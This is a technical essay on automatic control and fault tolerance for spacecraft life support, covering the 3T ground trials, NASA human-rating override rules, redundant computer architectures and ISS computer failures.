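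The test covered eight scenarios with 13 real and simulated pieces of equipment, and every program worked as intended. Because the power controller enforced the battery limits, the manager could not drain the batteries by scheduling too much. But a bad priority list could still have led the power controller to switch off a vital fan first. For life support, a designer would want to fix some equipment at the top of that list so that the manager could not move it.

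### A rising carbon dioxide reading, level by level

Jones outlines a four-level hierarchy that UTC Aerospace Systems, an equipment manufacturer, proposed in 2018 for life support in deep space. The levels are sensors and actuators, the subsystem, a central life-support manager, and the whole habitat. The example below follows one fault through these levels on the imaginary Mars craft, which carries four people in a 100-cubic-metre cabin.

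The carbon dioxide is steady at 2 mmHg when a valve jams partway and halves the airflow through the remover. The crew adds 0.7 mmHg an hour, so the remover must have been taking out about 35% of the gas in the cabin each hour. With half the airflow it takes out about 17.5%, and the level climbs towards 4 mmHg:

*pressure = 4 − 2 × e^(−0.175t), with t in hours*

It passes NASA's one-hour limit of 3 mmHg after about four hours.

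**Sensor and actuator.** Within seconds, the valve's position switch does not match the command. The valve's electronics repeat the command once and then report a fault. The cabin sensor helps little at this stage because it reads only 2.06 mmHg after ten minutes.

At the subsystem level, the remover's controller first checks whether the jammed valve has left a path to vacuum. If it has, the controller immediately closes a separate isolation valve without approval from a higher level. Otherwise, it moves the jammed valve back and forth to free it and speeds up the blower. If neither measure works, the controller reports that the unit is at half capacity.

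**Life-support manager.** After an hour, carbon dioxide in the cabin is at 2.3 mmHg. The manager uses this reading and the report of lost capacity to predict that the level will pass 3 mmHg in another three hours. It can start a second remover, but that takes power that other systems also need. The manager also lowers the Sabatier reactor's expected supply of carbon dioxide.

**Habitat.** The top level switches off an experiment to free power for the second carbon dioxide remover, postpones an exercise session, alerts the crew and sends a report to Earth. Postponing exercise would not be enough without the second remover, because the crew would have to exhale a quarter less carbon dioxide to stay at 3 mmHg with half the removal capacity.

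Now suppose the upper two computers have crashed. The damaged remover keeps running, and carbon dioxide in the cabin settles near 4 mmHg, too high for comfort but well below the emergency limit. An alarm wired directly to the cabin sensor alerts the crew, who start the second unit by hand. The crew is safe because the remover can run and the alarm can sound without the supervisor.

### Decades of plans for a supervisor

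Engineers have proposed this kind of arrangement since the 1960s. Jones describes a 1966 study by the American aerospace company General Dynamics that planned automatic control of pressure, temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, with manual overrides. People would start, shut down and maintain the equipment.

According to *Automation of closed environments in space for human comfort and safety*, eight people were to live aboard NASA's Space Station Freedom, the predecessor of the ISS design, for 90 days without ground support. *Control/Monitor Instrumentation for Environmental Control and Life Support Systems* (1986) presents automatic control as a way to give the crew more time for experiments and commercial work. Jones reports that engineers demonstrated automatic control of three station processors in 1987, with authority divided among the crew, an upper controller and local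 controllers.

Between 1989 and 1991, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the University of Alabama in Huntsville and Boeing worked on a four-tier version with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. They hoped life support on Space Station Freedom would eventually be fully autonomous. But in 1990 one of the project's researchers warned that complete automation might not be feasible because it would require changes to the underlying processes and control strategies. A year later, the planned controls were still "basically open loop and heavily monitored", meaning they mostly followed a schedule while people watched the results.

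NASA cut back Space Station Freedom in 1991 and soon afterwards dropped the station's planned supervisory control. The ISS inherited Freedom's subsystems, and engineers expected to add supervisory control in an upgrade. In 2006 NASA also gave up automatic fault recovery for the water system, a much smaller part of the same goal. Its life-support technology roadmaps of 2010 and 2015 did not include automation, although its 2015 robotics roadmap named life support as a system that could become autonomous.

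NASA managed without supervisory control partly because the cabin and tanks give people time to respond, so these decisions do not prove that such control cannot work. Jones makes a similar point about a 1966 crewed test of recycling equipment. The chamber's air absorbed swings in oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, so the equipment did not need close control.

### What 3T did in two ground tests

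While the station flew without a supervisor, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center were running one, called 3T, on real equipment. The software came from robotics and was named for its three tiers. It used procedures and planning rules that people had written and had no learned component.

*Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes three tiers of control. At the bottom, small programs called skills read sensors and operate devices. In the middle, a sequencer selects a procedure that suits current conditions and runs its steps. At the top, a planner works out which tasks to perform and when. If a skill cannot reach or hold its target state, it notifies the sequencer, which tries another method and, if none works, puts the equipment in a safe state. The planner can then make a new plan.

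*Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes how a sequencer flushes concentrated brine from a water filter. The sequencer starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump, and turns one valve to relieve the pressure downstream before turning the valve that releases the brine. It counts a valve step as complete only when the valve's position matches the command.

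The first major trial was a 91-day test in 1997, with four people in a sealed chamber. Wheat in a second chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional equipment regenerated it for the other three. 3T moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the two chambers, an airlock, storage tanks and a waste incinerator. Its planner also scheduled planting, harvesting and incineration. *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, 2001) reports that the software ran for 73 days in a row.

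*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) reports that engineers in earlier tests had staffed the control console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With 3T, they typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. A week with two incinerations would take 18 to 20 hours.

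People still calibrated sensors, started the incinerator's software by hand, copied data logs between computers three times a week, and adjusted control strategies that nobody had tried for so long before. When nutrient problems killed some of the wheat, they planted extra crops and corrected the nutrients themselves. They also suspended parts of the automation when it could have hurt someone, for instance to keep 3T from injecting carbon dioxide while people were in the plant chamber. The software kept monitoring during these suspensions and could still raise warnings.

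*Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998), an early report on the trial, describes a crew that steps in only for exceptional or novel situations. But in the later account, test engineers do this instead, and the test rules allowed them to monitor and command the system only from the control room. The trial is therefore good evidence that automation can save labour, but weaker evidence that four busy astronauts could supervise it alone.

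The second trial used a more complicated water-recovery system, with about 200 sensors and actuators and four stages: microbes, reverse osmosis, evaporation and final purification. Bonasso and colleagues say the software ran around the clock for 16 months, keeping the water levels steady and shutting down the relevant pumps if the pressure in one of the microbe tubes rose too high. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that over one 12-month period it ran 98.75% of the time. One engineer at a time checked on it remotely three or four times a day, including weekends, and went to the laboratory when something needed fixing. Some clogs of microbes, for example, needed a manual procedure to clear them.

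The 16 months of testing support only limited conclusions, because the test was uncrewed and nobody's life depended on the system. Bonasso and colleagues also note that the engineers running the test provided most of the top-level control. The results are therefore mainly evidence for the sequencer and the skills below it, and less so for the planner.

Bonasso and colleagues open their article with a design meeting in which the manager chooses cheap pumps that give no speed signal. One pressure sensor would have to serve eight tubes, so the software would need three to five minutes to detect whether a pump had responded to a command. The team accepted this delay because an engineer judged that the pressure would not build up enough in that time to open the relief valve. In a faster process, choosing the cheap pumps could have made automatic control unsafe.

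Kortenkamp and colleagues also report that even small changes to the equipment or goals required significant reprogramming, and that engineers had to stop the autonomy software to recalibrate a sensor. A year later, Schreckenghost and colleagues say a person or the software could take a sensor offline without interrupting control, so the team may have fixed the recalibration problem. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes a later version that ran a wastewater distiller continuously and let people take over any part of it.

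### Do more layers make the crew safer?

In 2003, Jones and Boulanger argued for basic low-level control largely because it is simple. They argued that reliable control needs as few components as possible.

The 3T tests do not refute this, because they measured hours of labour and running time, not whether a simpler controller would have failed less often. If the equipment depends on its supervisor, the 98.75% uptime even supports Boulanger and Jones's case, since the remaining 1.25% amounts to about 110 hours a year. In the imaginary cabin, if the carbon dioxide remover stopped whenever the supervisor did, any outage longer than about 1.4 hours would push carbon dioxide past NASA's limit. With independent local control, the same outages would mostly reduce efficiency. The software in the test was not built to flight standards, and some of its downtime may have been planned, but the example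 shows why the basic loops should not depend on a supervisor.

Advocates of autonomy argue instead from the demands of the mission. *Application of Intelligent Control to Material Circulation in Advanced Life Support Systems* (2005) calls an autonomous supervision and control system essential because crews are small and signals are delayed. Biswas and colleagues add that the subsystems interact on different time scales, so it is hard to write local procedures that account for every interaction. Poor coordination also wastes resources, so the mission has to carry more. In *Planner-Based Control of Advanced Life Support Systems*, Muscettola, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2005) argue that a fully integrated system needs high-level strategies as well as numerical control.

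Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the tanks. If poor coordination stopped the Sabatier reactor, a crew of four would lose about 1.9 kg of recovered water a day. Over 900 days that is 1.7 tonnes, a serious loss for a Mars mission, but with a reasonable reserve the crew would have days to notice and correct the problem. If the tank between the carbon dioxide remover and the reactor held only 1 kg of gas, it would fill in six hours, and the crew would have much less time to coordinate the two by hand before the ship had to vent gas. Jones himself accepts that tighter recycling and smaller stores would require more capable control.

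Boulanger and Jones therefore have the better case for the loops that keep people breathing from hour to hour, which should be simple and able to keep working on their own. The case for a supervisory computer is stronger for managing scarce resources over months and for running an empty ship, where no crew can coordinate the systems. Distance alone does not make a supervisor necessary, because a crew with good displays and large tanks could do some of this work itself. Researchers have also tried using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to allocate resources in simulated life support.

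### What the human-rating rules require

NASA's rules restrict how a designer can divide authority, but they do not prescribe any of the three arrangements. The NASA software engineering handbook page *7.24 – Human Rated Software Requirements* reproduces the wording of NASA-STD-8719.29. Three of the requirements matter most here.

The rule on autonomous operation requires the craft to be able to perform autonomously the "system and subsystem functions which, if lost, would result in a catastrophic event". NASA defines autonomously as independently of Earth, so an astronaut opening a valve by hand would qualify. NASA's *HR-39 – Autonomous Operation*, the handbook's guidance on this rule, also requires the craft to be able to put itself in a safe state without anyone's help if the crew is unavailable or incapacitated. This matters for life support because too much carbon dioxide or too little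 oxygen impairs the people who would have to respond.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out a version of the autonomy requirement for deep-space craft other than Orion. It changes the term to "autonomous-from-Earth" and lets each programme decide how much more autonomy it needs. The goal is to make critical functions fully independent of outside control. A programme may not need autonomy against a slow hazard if the crew has another spacecraft to return to Earth in. This exception is useful near the Moon, but on the way to Mars even a slow hazard could harm the crew before they got home.

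The second requirement is that the crew can "monitor, operate, and control" the craft's systems where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an aborted mission. Bayt reasons that people need to know the craft's condition to judge whether to intervene, and that in many situations they improve the craft's performance. The crew does not need a switch for every valve. In Bayt's example, one throttle can replace separate control of a rocket engine's many propellant valves. The equivalent for a carbon dioxide remover might be a single command that stops it and seals it off from vacuum.

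The third requirement lets the crew "manually override higher level software control and automation", unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Bayt explains that software at the highest level of the system is critical enough to need a specific rule. The exception matters when, for example, the carbon dioxide remover is emptying a bed into space. An override that froze the valves halfway could leave a path to vacuum, so the remover should close them before handing over control. A tired or surprised crew might still use an override badly.

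Other rules protect the craft from its operators and software. Bayt requires it to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, including someone on the ground, even after one system has failed. The craft must also be able to limit the harm from hazardous behaviour by critical software, because it is very difficult to prove that complex software has none. Emergency equipment does not count towards the required failure tolerance, so a designer cannot use the crew's breathing masks to justify a vent that opens too easily.

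### Who may command what

One way to apply these rules is to list, for each action, who may command it, who must confirm it, and which physical inhibit remains. An inhibit, such as a second valve or a locking pin, blocks an action whatever the software commands. The table below is an example for the imaginary Mars craft with its crew aboard, not a NASA allocation.

| Action | Who may command it | Who must confirm it | Physical inhibit that remains |
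|---|---|---|---|
| Change a fan speed | The fan's controller, the life-support manager or the crew | Nobody within the normal range; a crew member for a full stop, except during a fire alarm | A circuit keeps the fan at a minimum speed unless the fire alarm or a hand switch cuts its power |
| Close a hatch valve, which lets air pass between modules | The life-support manager, if two pressure sensors indicate a leak on the other side, or the crew | Nobody in advance; the crew checks afterwards | A hand crank on each side can reopen the valve without power |
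| Vent a module to space, for example to put out a fire | The crew only | A second crew member, after both have checked that the module is empty and its hatch is closed | Two valves in series with separate power supplies, and a locking pin that someone must remove by hand |
| Shut off oxygen | The generator's controller for its own unit; the life-support manager or the crew for the whole supply | Nobody in advance; a crew member must review it within a few hours | A reserve tank feeds the cabin through a hand valve that no computer can close |

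A computer can shut off the oxygen without permission but cannot vent a module, because the crew has about two days to reverse a mistaken oxygen shut-off and perhaps only minutes to close a vent if the module's hatch is open. Waiting for permission to shut off the oxygen could also be dangerous if hydrogen is leaking into it. In a small capsule or a spacesuit, oxygen would need stricter protection.

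The vent needs three inhibits because of Bayt's rule about an operator's mistake during an existing failure. If one of the two valves has already stuck open, perhaps unnoticed, and someone opens the other by mistake, only the pin keeps the air in. The pin also stops a wrong command from the habitat computer, even if a software defect has bypassed the confirmation step.

Waiting for the crew to confirm an action can cause harm, especially if a large leak starts while they are asleep. The manager can therefore close the hatch valve first and let the crew check its decision afterwards. The full-size hatch stays under human control because closing it could trap someone. To stop a large leak through an open hatch, the crew must therefore sleep close enough to reach it in time, or the designer must provide a powered hatch that people can open from either side.

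The division of control in the table would change when the crew leaves the ship. The life-support manager could then turn off the oxygen and most of the fans without anyone's approval, and the crew would leave the vent's locking pin in place. But a single false "no crew aboard" signal could give the manager this authority while people were asleep inside. Two departing astronauts should therefore have to set the uncrewed mode with a physical key, and anyone aboard should be able to cancel it with a hand switch by the hatch.

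## Arranging redundant computers so that one fault cannot stop them all

Any division of authority depends on computers that can break. Spacecraft carry several copies of the important ones, but the copies help only if a single fault leaves enough of them working. Hodson and colleagues explain how designers can show this to NASA. The designers identify which parts one fault could disable together, state which failures the craft must survive, and then choose a way to block a failed computer's output or switch to another computer. The space station lost a whole set of redundant computers in 2001 and again in 2007, which shows why each step matters.

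### Marking out what one fault can disable

A fault containment region is a set of components that a single fault could disable together, usually because they share a power supply, a clock signal or a circuit board. Suppose the imaginary Mars craft has three life-support computers, A, B and C. If A and B draw power from the same bus, a short circuit there stops both, even if everything else about them is separate. Two computers connected by a data cable are usually still in separate regions if the designers can show that the connection is electrically isolated.

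NASA's human-rating standard requires a craft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. Hodson and colleagues treat any number of failures inside one region as one failure, so a craft that must survive *f* failures must survive the loss of *f* whole regions, not just *f* chips.

If losing several functions together could kill the crew, a craft that must survive *f* faults needs those functions spread across at least *f* + 1 regions, because *f* faults could stop everything in *f* regions. On a craft that must survive one failure, the controllers of the main carbon dioxide remover and its backup need separate regions. To survive two, the craft needs a third way to remove the gas, with its controller in a third region. Even then, a failed controller must not be able to interfere with the working ones.

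Separate regions can still fail together if a fire reaches them all, a power surge gets past their protection, or they run the same defective software. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Because radiation routinely flips bits in spacecraft computers, a craft that has already lost one computer must still be able to cope with a flipped bit in another.

### Stating how a computer may fail

A count of failures is not enough, because some failures are much harder to survive than others. Hodson and colleagues ask designers to write a failure hypothesis, which lists the kinds of failure that the craft can tolerate, as seen from outside the failed region. For a computer that commands a carbon dioxide remover, the main kinds might look like this:

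| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing output | The command to close the vacuum valve never arrives |
| Wrong output that looks valid | The computer commands the valve to open when it should be closed |
| Output at the wrong time | The valve opens before another valve has sealed off the cabin |
| Output that differs between receivers | One unit receives "open" and another receives "closed" |

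Missing output is the easiest failure to handle because the rest of the system can detect it. Designers may leave a type of failure off the list of those the system must tolerate if they can show that it would be harmless, or rare enough given how serious its consequences would be. Hodson and colleagues caution against optimism here, because one failure not on the list could bring down the whole system. Where data are lacking, they recommend overestimating how often dangerous failures occur, for instance by assuming that 10% of failures produce wrong values.

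### Voting and middle values

Failures with a short time to effect often require masking, which blocks a wrong command before it reaches a valve.

The best-known form of masking is a majority vote. Three computers calculate the same command, and the valve's electronics follow any two that agree. If each computer has a 10% chance of failing during the mission, the chance that at least two fail is

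*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%*

compared with 10% for a single computer. This assumes that the computers fail independently and that nobody repairs them.

Redundant sensors rarely give exactly the same reading, so a controller can use the middle value. If three cabin pressure sensors read 101, 100 and 15 kPa, the middle value is 100 kPa. The average would be 72 kPa, and a controller using it would pump gas into a cabin already at normal pressure.

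Middle-value selection can still go wrong when several computers each do it independently. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a common design that also discards any reading too far from the last middle value. Suppose the limit is 2 kPa, the outer sensors read 99.1 and 102.9 kPa, and the middle one fluctuates around 101 kPa. A computer that samples the middle sensor at 101.2 discards the low reading, while one that samples it at 100.8 discards the high reading. Although nothing has broken, the two computers are now using different sets of sensors, and their outputs may later diverge.

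Redundant computers can avoid choosing different values by exchanging readings first. In an example from Hodson and colleagues, three flight computers exchange altimeter data in two rounds until they hold identical copies, then take the middle value. If one altimeter is faulty, the middle value is either a good reading or a faulty one that lies between two good ones.

### Self-checking pairs

In a self-checking pair, two processors do the same calculation and send a result only if they agree. This improves integrity, which means that output is either correct or recognisably wrong. A receiver can act on any message that arrives, because it would be wrong only if both processors made the same mistake. According to Hodson and colleagues, engineers accept a rate of about one such failure in a trillion hours for purpose-built pairs.

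The drawback is that the pair has lower availability, meaning it is less likely to give an output when the craft needs it, because it stops giving output if either processor fails. If each processor has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing the pair is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Adding a second pair reduces the chance of losing everything to 3.6%, but requires four processors.

Equipment must also stay safe when a computer stops sending commands. A spring can close a carbon dioxide remover's vacuum valve to keep the cabin sealed, while a ventilation fan should keep running. If designers add self-checking computers without deciding what each valve and motor does when commands stop, they only replace one hazard with another.

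### When receivers get different messages

Voting depends on every healthy computer starting with the same information. In a Byzantine failure, a faulty unit undermines this by sending different information to different receivers. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors.

Suppose a faulty sensor unit reports a valve's position as "open" to computer A and "closed" to computer B. After the computers exchange messages, A has "open" from the sensor unit and a report from B that the unit sent "closed". A would have the same two messages if the sensor unit were working and B were faulty. In that case A should use "open", and because A cannot distinguish the two cases, it must use "open" here too. By the same reasoning, B must use "closed", so the two working computers act on opposite readings.

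Adding computer C solves the problem. If the faulty sensor unit sends "open" to A and B and "closed" to C, all three computers have two reports of "open" and one of "closed" after the exchange, so they all choose "open". That may be wrong, but they agree, and readings from other sensors can correct it. If C is faulty instead, A and B each have the sensor unit's original message and an accurate copy from the other, which together outvote C.

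Surviving one Byzantine failure thus takes four participants, including the sensor unit. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the general result that surviving *f* such failures takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, so surviving two takes at least seven. Fewer are enough if each message carries a signature that a faulty unit cannot forge.

The Space Shuttle had a failure of this kind on the launch pad before its STS-124 mission. On 13 May 2008, while technicians were loading propellant, computer 4 began to disagree with the other three flight computers. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with the rest. NASASpaceflight's *ISS is GO for STS-124 pending Soyuz latest* (2008) reported the resulting 2-1-1 split and a plan to replace a card in FA2, a unit that passes sensor data to the computers. During troubleshooting, the last two computers also began to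 disagree with each other.

All four computers were healthy. According to NASA, a diode in FA2 had cracked, which shortened some of the electrical pulses the unit sent. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so computer 4 missed the short pulses first, and computer 2 missed them as the crack widened. Goodloe and Pike's *Toward Monitoring Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems* concludes that the Shuttle removed good computers one after another and failed to act on the bad unit. NASA blames the fault-handling logic, because four computers were enough to tolerate the fault if that logic had been right.

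Goodloe and Pike speculate that the Shuttle's designers thought Byzantine failures too rare to justify the extra complexity. Complexity would have been a reasonable concern, since more hardware means more parts that can break. But engineers probably underestimate these failures, which are often brief and hard to reproduce. NASA also describes a radiation test of a controller chip for a data network used in cars and aircraft. The damaged chip sent messages slightly too early or too late, so only some of the other chips accepted them, and the network split into groups. In several runs the whole system eventually failed. Because the chip was irradiated deliberately, the test shows that radiation can cause the problem but not how often it would happen in flight.

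Whether life support needs full Byzantine protection depends on what the computers control. In a large cabin, two computers could disagree about the carbon dioxide level for several minutes without harming anyone, but the risk of a disagreement about whether a valve to vacuum is closed justifies the extra computer and round of messages.

### What a missed failure costs

A cheaper arrangement has one primary computer and one standby, but the standby takes over only if something detects that the primary has failed. Engineers use the term coverage for the fraction of failures that a protective method catches.

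Suppose a computer has a 10% chance of failing during the mission. With perfect detection and a standby that cannot fail while it is switched off, the chance of losing both is about 0.5%. If the system detects only half of the primary's failures, the chance rises to about 5%. The calculation is

*chance of system failure = p × [(1 − c) + c × q]*

where *p* is the chance that the primary fails, *c* is the coverage, and *q* is the chance that the standby fails too. For a standby that stays off until needed, *q* is about 5%, because on average it runs for only half the mission. For one that runs throughout, *q* is 10%.

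| Failures detected | Standby off until needed | Standby running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| None | 10% | 10% |

At 50% coverage, half of the primary's failures never trigger a switch, so adding more standby computers cannot bring the chance of system failure below 5%. Improving detection reduces that chance much more. On these assumptions, a primary with a running standby is as reliable as three voting computers only if the system detects at least 80% of failures.

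That may be hard to achieve. Hodson and colleagues say designers typically assume coverage below 50% for a computer's built-in self-tests and for watchdog timers, which restart a computer that stops sending a regular signal. When they modelled a primary computer with a backup, the predicted reliability over a year was 62% higher with perfect detection than with imperfect detection. They also want designers to account for false detections, since a failed computer may wrongly report a healthy one as faulty and use up a backup.

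People can raise the coverage when a failure develops slowly, provided that an independent alarm prompts them to select the standby.

### How crewed spacecraft have arranged their computers

Designers have combined these methods in several ways. Most of the computers in the table were built mainly to fly the craft, though some also help run life support.

| Spacecraft | Main computers | Response to a failed computer | Other protection |
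|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | One guidance computer in the command module and one in the lunar module | No identical spare in the same craft | Manual control, navigation from the ground, and a simpler abort computer in the lunar module |
| Space Shuttle | Four computers running the same flight-critical program | The computers compare results, and hydraulic actuators let the majority overpower a wrong command | A fifth computer with separately written software |
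| ISS, American segment | Three command computers | One controls, a second runs as a backup and a third is on standby | Computers in another module can restart all three |
| ISS, Russian segment | Two sets of three identical channels | Majority vote within each set | Thrusters on docked spacecraft can help hold the station steady |
| Orion | Four flight control modules in two boxes, each module a self-checking pair | A module whose processors disagree goes silent, and another supplies the output | A separate computer with different backup software |
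| Crew Dragon | Reportedly three computers, each with paired processors | The computers reportedly compare results | Manual control by the crew |

The Shuttle's design changed before it flew. In the design Sklaroff described in 1976, the fifth computer did work that was not critical to flight. In the later design described in *Data Processing*, a backup program was available during critical phases in case the main software failed. SpaceX has published few details of Crew Dragon's computers, so that row is less certain than the others.

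Losing Apollo's guidance computer did not cut off the crew's air, because life support relied mostly on mechanical regulators and hand valves. Orion's computers have more to do, but they should also cope better with repeated failures. When a voting system is down to two computers, it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which one is wrong. A self-checking module can continue alone because it checks its own output.

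### Three command computers lost in a day

The primary command computer in the American segment of the International Space Station lost access to its hard drive and failed on the evening of 24 April 2001, while the shuttle Endeavour was docked there. *Computer problems overcome during STS-100* (Burt, 2001) reports that the backup, running identical software, took over automatically.

Eight hours later, computer 2 began having trouble with its own hard drive. Flight controllers switched to computer 3, which also failed. After they tried to reset it, Houston lost all data from the station, and the crew could not connect to any of the American segment's computers. Houston and the station crew could communicate only through Endeavour.

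The controllers sent a command to turn off a light in the Destiny laboratory that the crew could see. The light went off, so computer 3 was still carrying out commands even though it sent nothing back. The crew pointed a television camera at the light and sent the picture through Endeavour. Controllers used it through the night to check whether their commands were getting through.

They eventually restarted computer 2, but it failed again 40 minutes later, leaving all three down. Two computers in the station's Unity module had a program for this situation, which engineers had named Mighty Mouse. *'Mighty Mouse' computer saves the day aboard station* (Harwood, 2001) explains that the program switched the power to each command computer off and on again. Computer 2 restarted normally, but ground controllers learned of the restart only when the astronaut Susan Helms checked the computer from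 a laptop.

Engineers first suspected a software defect. A few days later they found that the hard drives in computers 1 and 3 had stopped spinning, according to *Unlikely failures triggered computer shutdowns* (Harwood, 2001). They attributed computer 2's trouble to a known problem that had not destroyed its drive. Voss asked whether there had been any warning, and a NASA manager told him it was "a total surprise to us".

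Two of the three drives would be very unlikely to fail almost together if their failures were independent. If each drive had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, two would fail on the same day about three times in a million days. Aviation Week's *Station's Warped Drives* later reported that engineers had found why the two drives failed almost together, and that the third computer had a different problem. All three computers depended on hard drives with moving parts, and losing the drive could shut down the whole computer.

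The Register (2001) reported that life support and other automatic functions were unaffected, which fits the station's layered control. But NASA could no longer monitor the station and lost most of its ability to command it, which would have become more dangerous if something else had broken before the link returned.

The crew replaced computer 1 with an identical machine from the station's experiments and later built a replacement for computer 3 from spare parts. Controllers also changed computer 2 so that a drive failure would no longer shut it down. NASA wanted at least two working command computers before Endeavour left, according to *Computers back online as shuttle undocking nears* (Harwood, 2001).

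For the longer term, NASA replaced the hard drives with memory that has no moving parts. Under the plan in Castle's *International Space Station Program Status* (2001), engineers would first fit the new memory to a computer that ran experiments, then to the backup command computer, which would take control only during non-critical periods. Upgrading one computer at a time meant that a defect in the new memory would not immediately affect all three command computers.

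In a later failure, described in *Space Station Computer Failure Knocks Out Communications Briefly*, one command computer failed and another took over as designed, but restoring communications with Earth still took about an hour. That would be too long for a life-support function with a time to effect of a few minutes.

### One wire to three computers

The Russian segment's computers used majority voting, which should have protected them better against a single faulty machine. On 13 June 2007 they all lost power. The shuttle Atlantis had arrived three days earlier with a new section of the station's frame and another pair of solar panels.

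James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, drew on the agency's internal reports for *Space Station* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). He writes that the station's atmosphere control system "seized up" and that the autopilot could no longer fire the thrusters that held the station steady. The computers also ran equipment that supplied oxygen and removed carbon dioxide (The Christian Science Monitor, *Troubles of an old space station*). NASA said the crew's air and water were in no immediate danger (Route Fifty, *NASA helps review space station failure*, 2007).

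Attitude control was the more urgent problem, because a station that turns the wrong way can lose sunlight on its solar panels and radio contact. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the shuttle Atlantis kept the station stable during the failure. Because the shuttle was due to leave within days, engineers also prepared to use thrusters on docked Russian spacecraft, according to *NASA Eyes Workarounds for Space Station Computer Glitch*.

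The timing misled the investigators. Astronauts had attached the new frame section about a minute before the computers failed, a NASA official recalled in Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008). Engineers suspected electrical noise from the new solar panels, or an effect of the larger metal structure moving through Earth's magnetic field. They also suspected that a power-monitoring device was sending false commands, so the crew used jumper cables to bypass it on two of the three computers that were down. By the time Atlantis left on 19 June, the computers seemed to be working normally.

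Over the following weeks, cosmonauts Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov took the equipment apart and found wet, corroded pins on the monitor's connectors. The monitor protected the computers from power surges by switching them off, and a "power off" line ran from it to all three supposedly independent processing units. Corrosion had short-circuited that line, and the short circuit acted as a command to shut down every unit. The jumper cables had kept the line inactive but also left the computers exposed to real surges.

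The water probably came from a nearby dehumidifier, part of the life-support equipment, that was turning on and off too often and releasing bursts of moisture. Its cold air also sometimes chilled the cables enough for water to condense on them. The dehumidifier's fault therefore disabled computers that helped to run life support.

In August the crew replaced the computers and found condensation and mould behind an old unit. One new cable was about 40 centimetres too short, so they kept the original, which showed no corrosion. They made a thermal barrier from a surplus reference book and grey tape, then removed the jumper cables.

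Voting protects against one channel giving a wrong answer, so it could not help when every channel had lost power. For this fault, the shared line put all three units in a single fault containment region. A separate monitor and "power off" line for each unit would have let the other two keep running after one short circuit. The designers would also have had to keep the monitors apart, or the same damp air could have corroded all three.

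Oberg argues that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the station's crew restored the computers with cables they had on board. *Space station computer crash a mystery* (Brumfiel, 2007) put the period of serious danger at about 48 hours. A Mars crew could go about that long without an oxygen supply, unless they could open a reserve tank by hand. They would also need a way to keep the craft pointed correctly without a docked shuttle to do it for them.

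## Guarding against a defect shared by every copy of the software

The failed hard drives of 2001 and the corroded wire of 2007 were physical faults, which designers can guard against with separate parts, power lines and locations. These measures don't protect against a defect in the program, because redundant computers usually run identical copies of it. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, point out that identical mechanical parts can back each other up when they fail independently. Identical programs given identical inputs do not provide this backup, because they share the same defects.

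### How three computers agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the imaginary Mars craft's three life-support computers count the minutes since launch in a 16-bit whole number, which cannot go above 32,767. The program swaps the carbon dioxide remover's beds when enough minutes have passed since the last swap. After 22 days and 18 hours, the count jumps to −32,768. The time since the last swap comes out as a large negative number, so the program never orders another swap. The bed in use fills up, and carbon dioxide starts to rise. All three computers have this error in the same minute, so the voting electronics receive three matching commands and pass them on.

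A defect shared by every copy of the software can make all the computers fail together, which engineers call a common-mode software failure. In NASA's human-rating document for deep-space craft, Bayt calls it "the most insidious failure mode". Voting and self-checks can usually trace a software malfunction to one device if a hardware fault caused it, but not if every copy of the program divides by zero or overruns its time limit. Restarting one or more computers may be the only way to restore all functions, and that can take longer than the time available before the failure causes harm.

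Careful development and long service make such defects rarer but do not rule them out. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another known case, according to Ashmore and colleagues, and no crewed spacecraft will build up a record nearly that long.

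### What shared failures do to the odds

Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, and any one of them can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of each computer's failures come from a defect that stops all three at once. With *p* for one computer's chance of failure and *β* for the shared fraction,

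*chance of losing all three ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]³ ≈ 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005*

or 1 in 20,000. The small shared fraction has made the loss of all three 50,000 times more likely. A fourth identical computer would barely change the result, because it reduces only the second term, which is already negligible.

Dissimilar redundancy reduces the first term by adding a backup that does the same job with a different design, so that it does not share the primary's defects.

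| Arrangement | Chance of losing the function |
|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three identical computers, all failures independent | 1 in 1 billion |
| Three identical computers, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same three, plus a dissimilar backup that fails once in 100 uses | 1 in 2 million |

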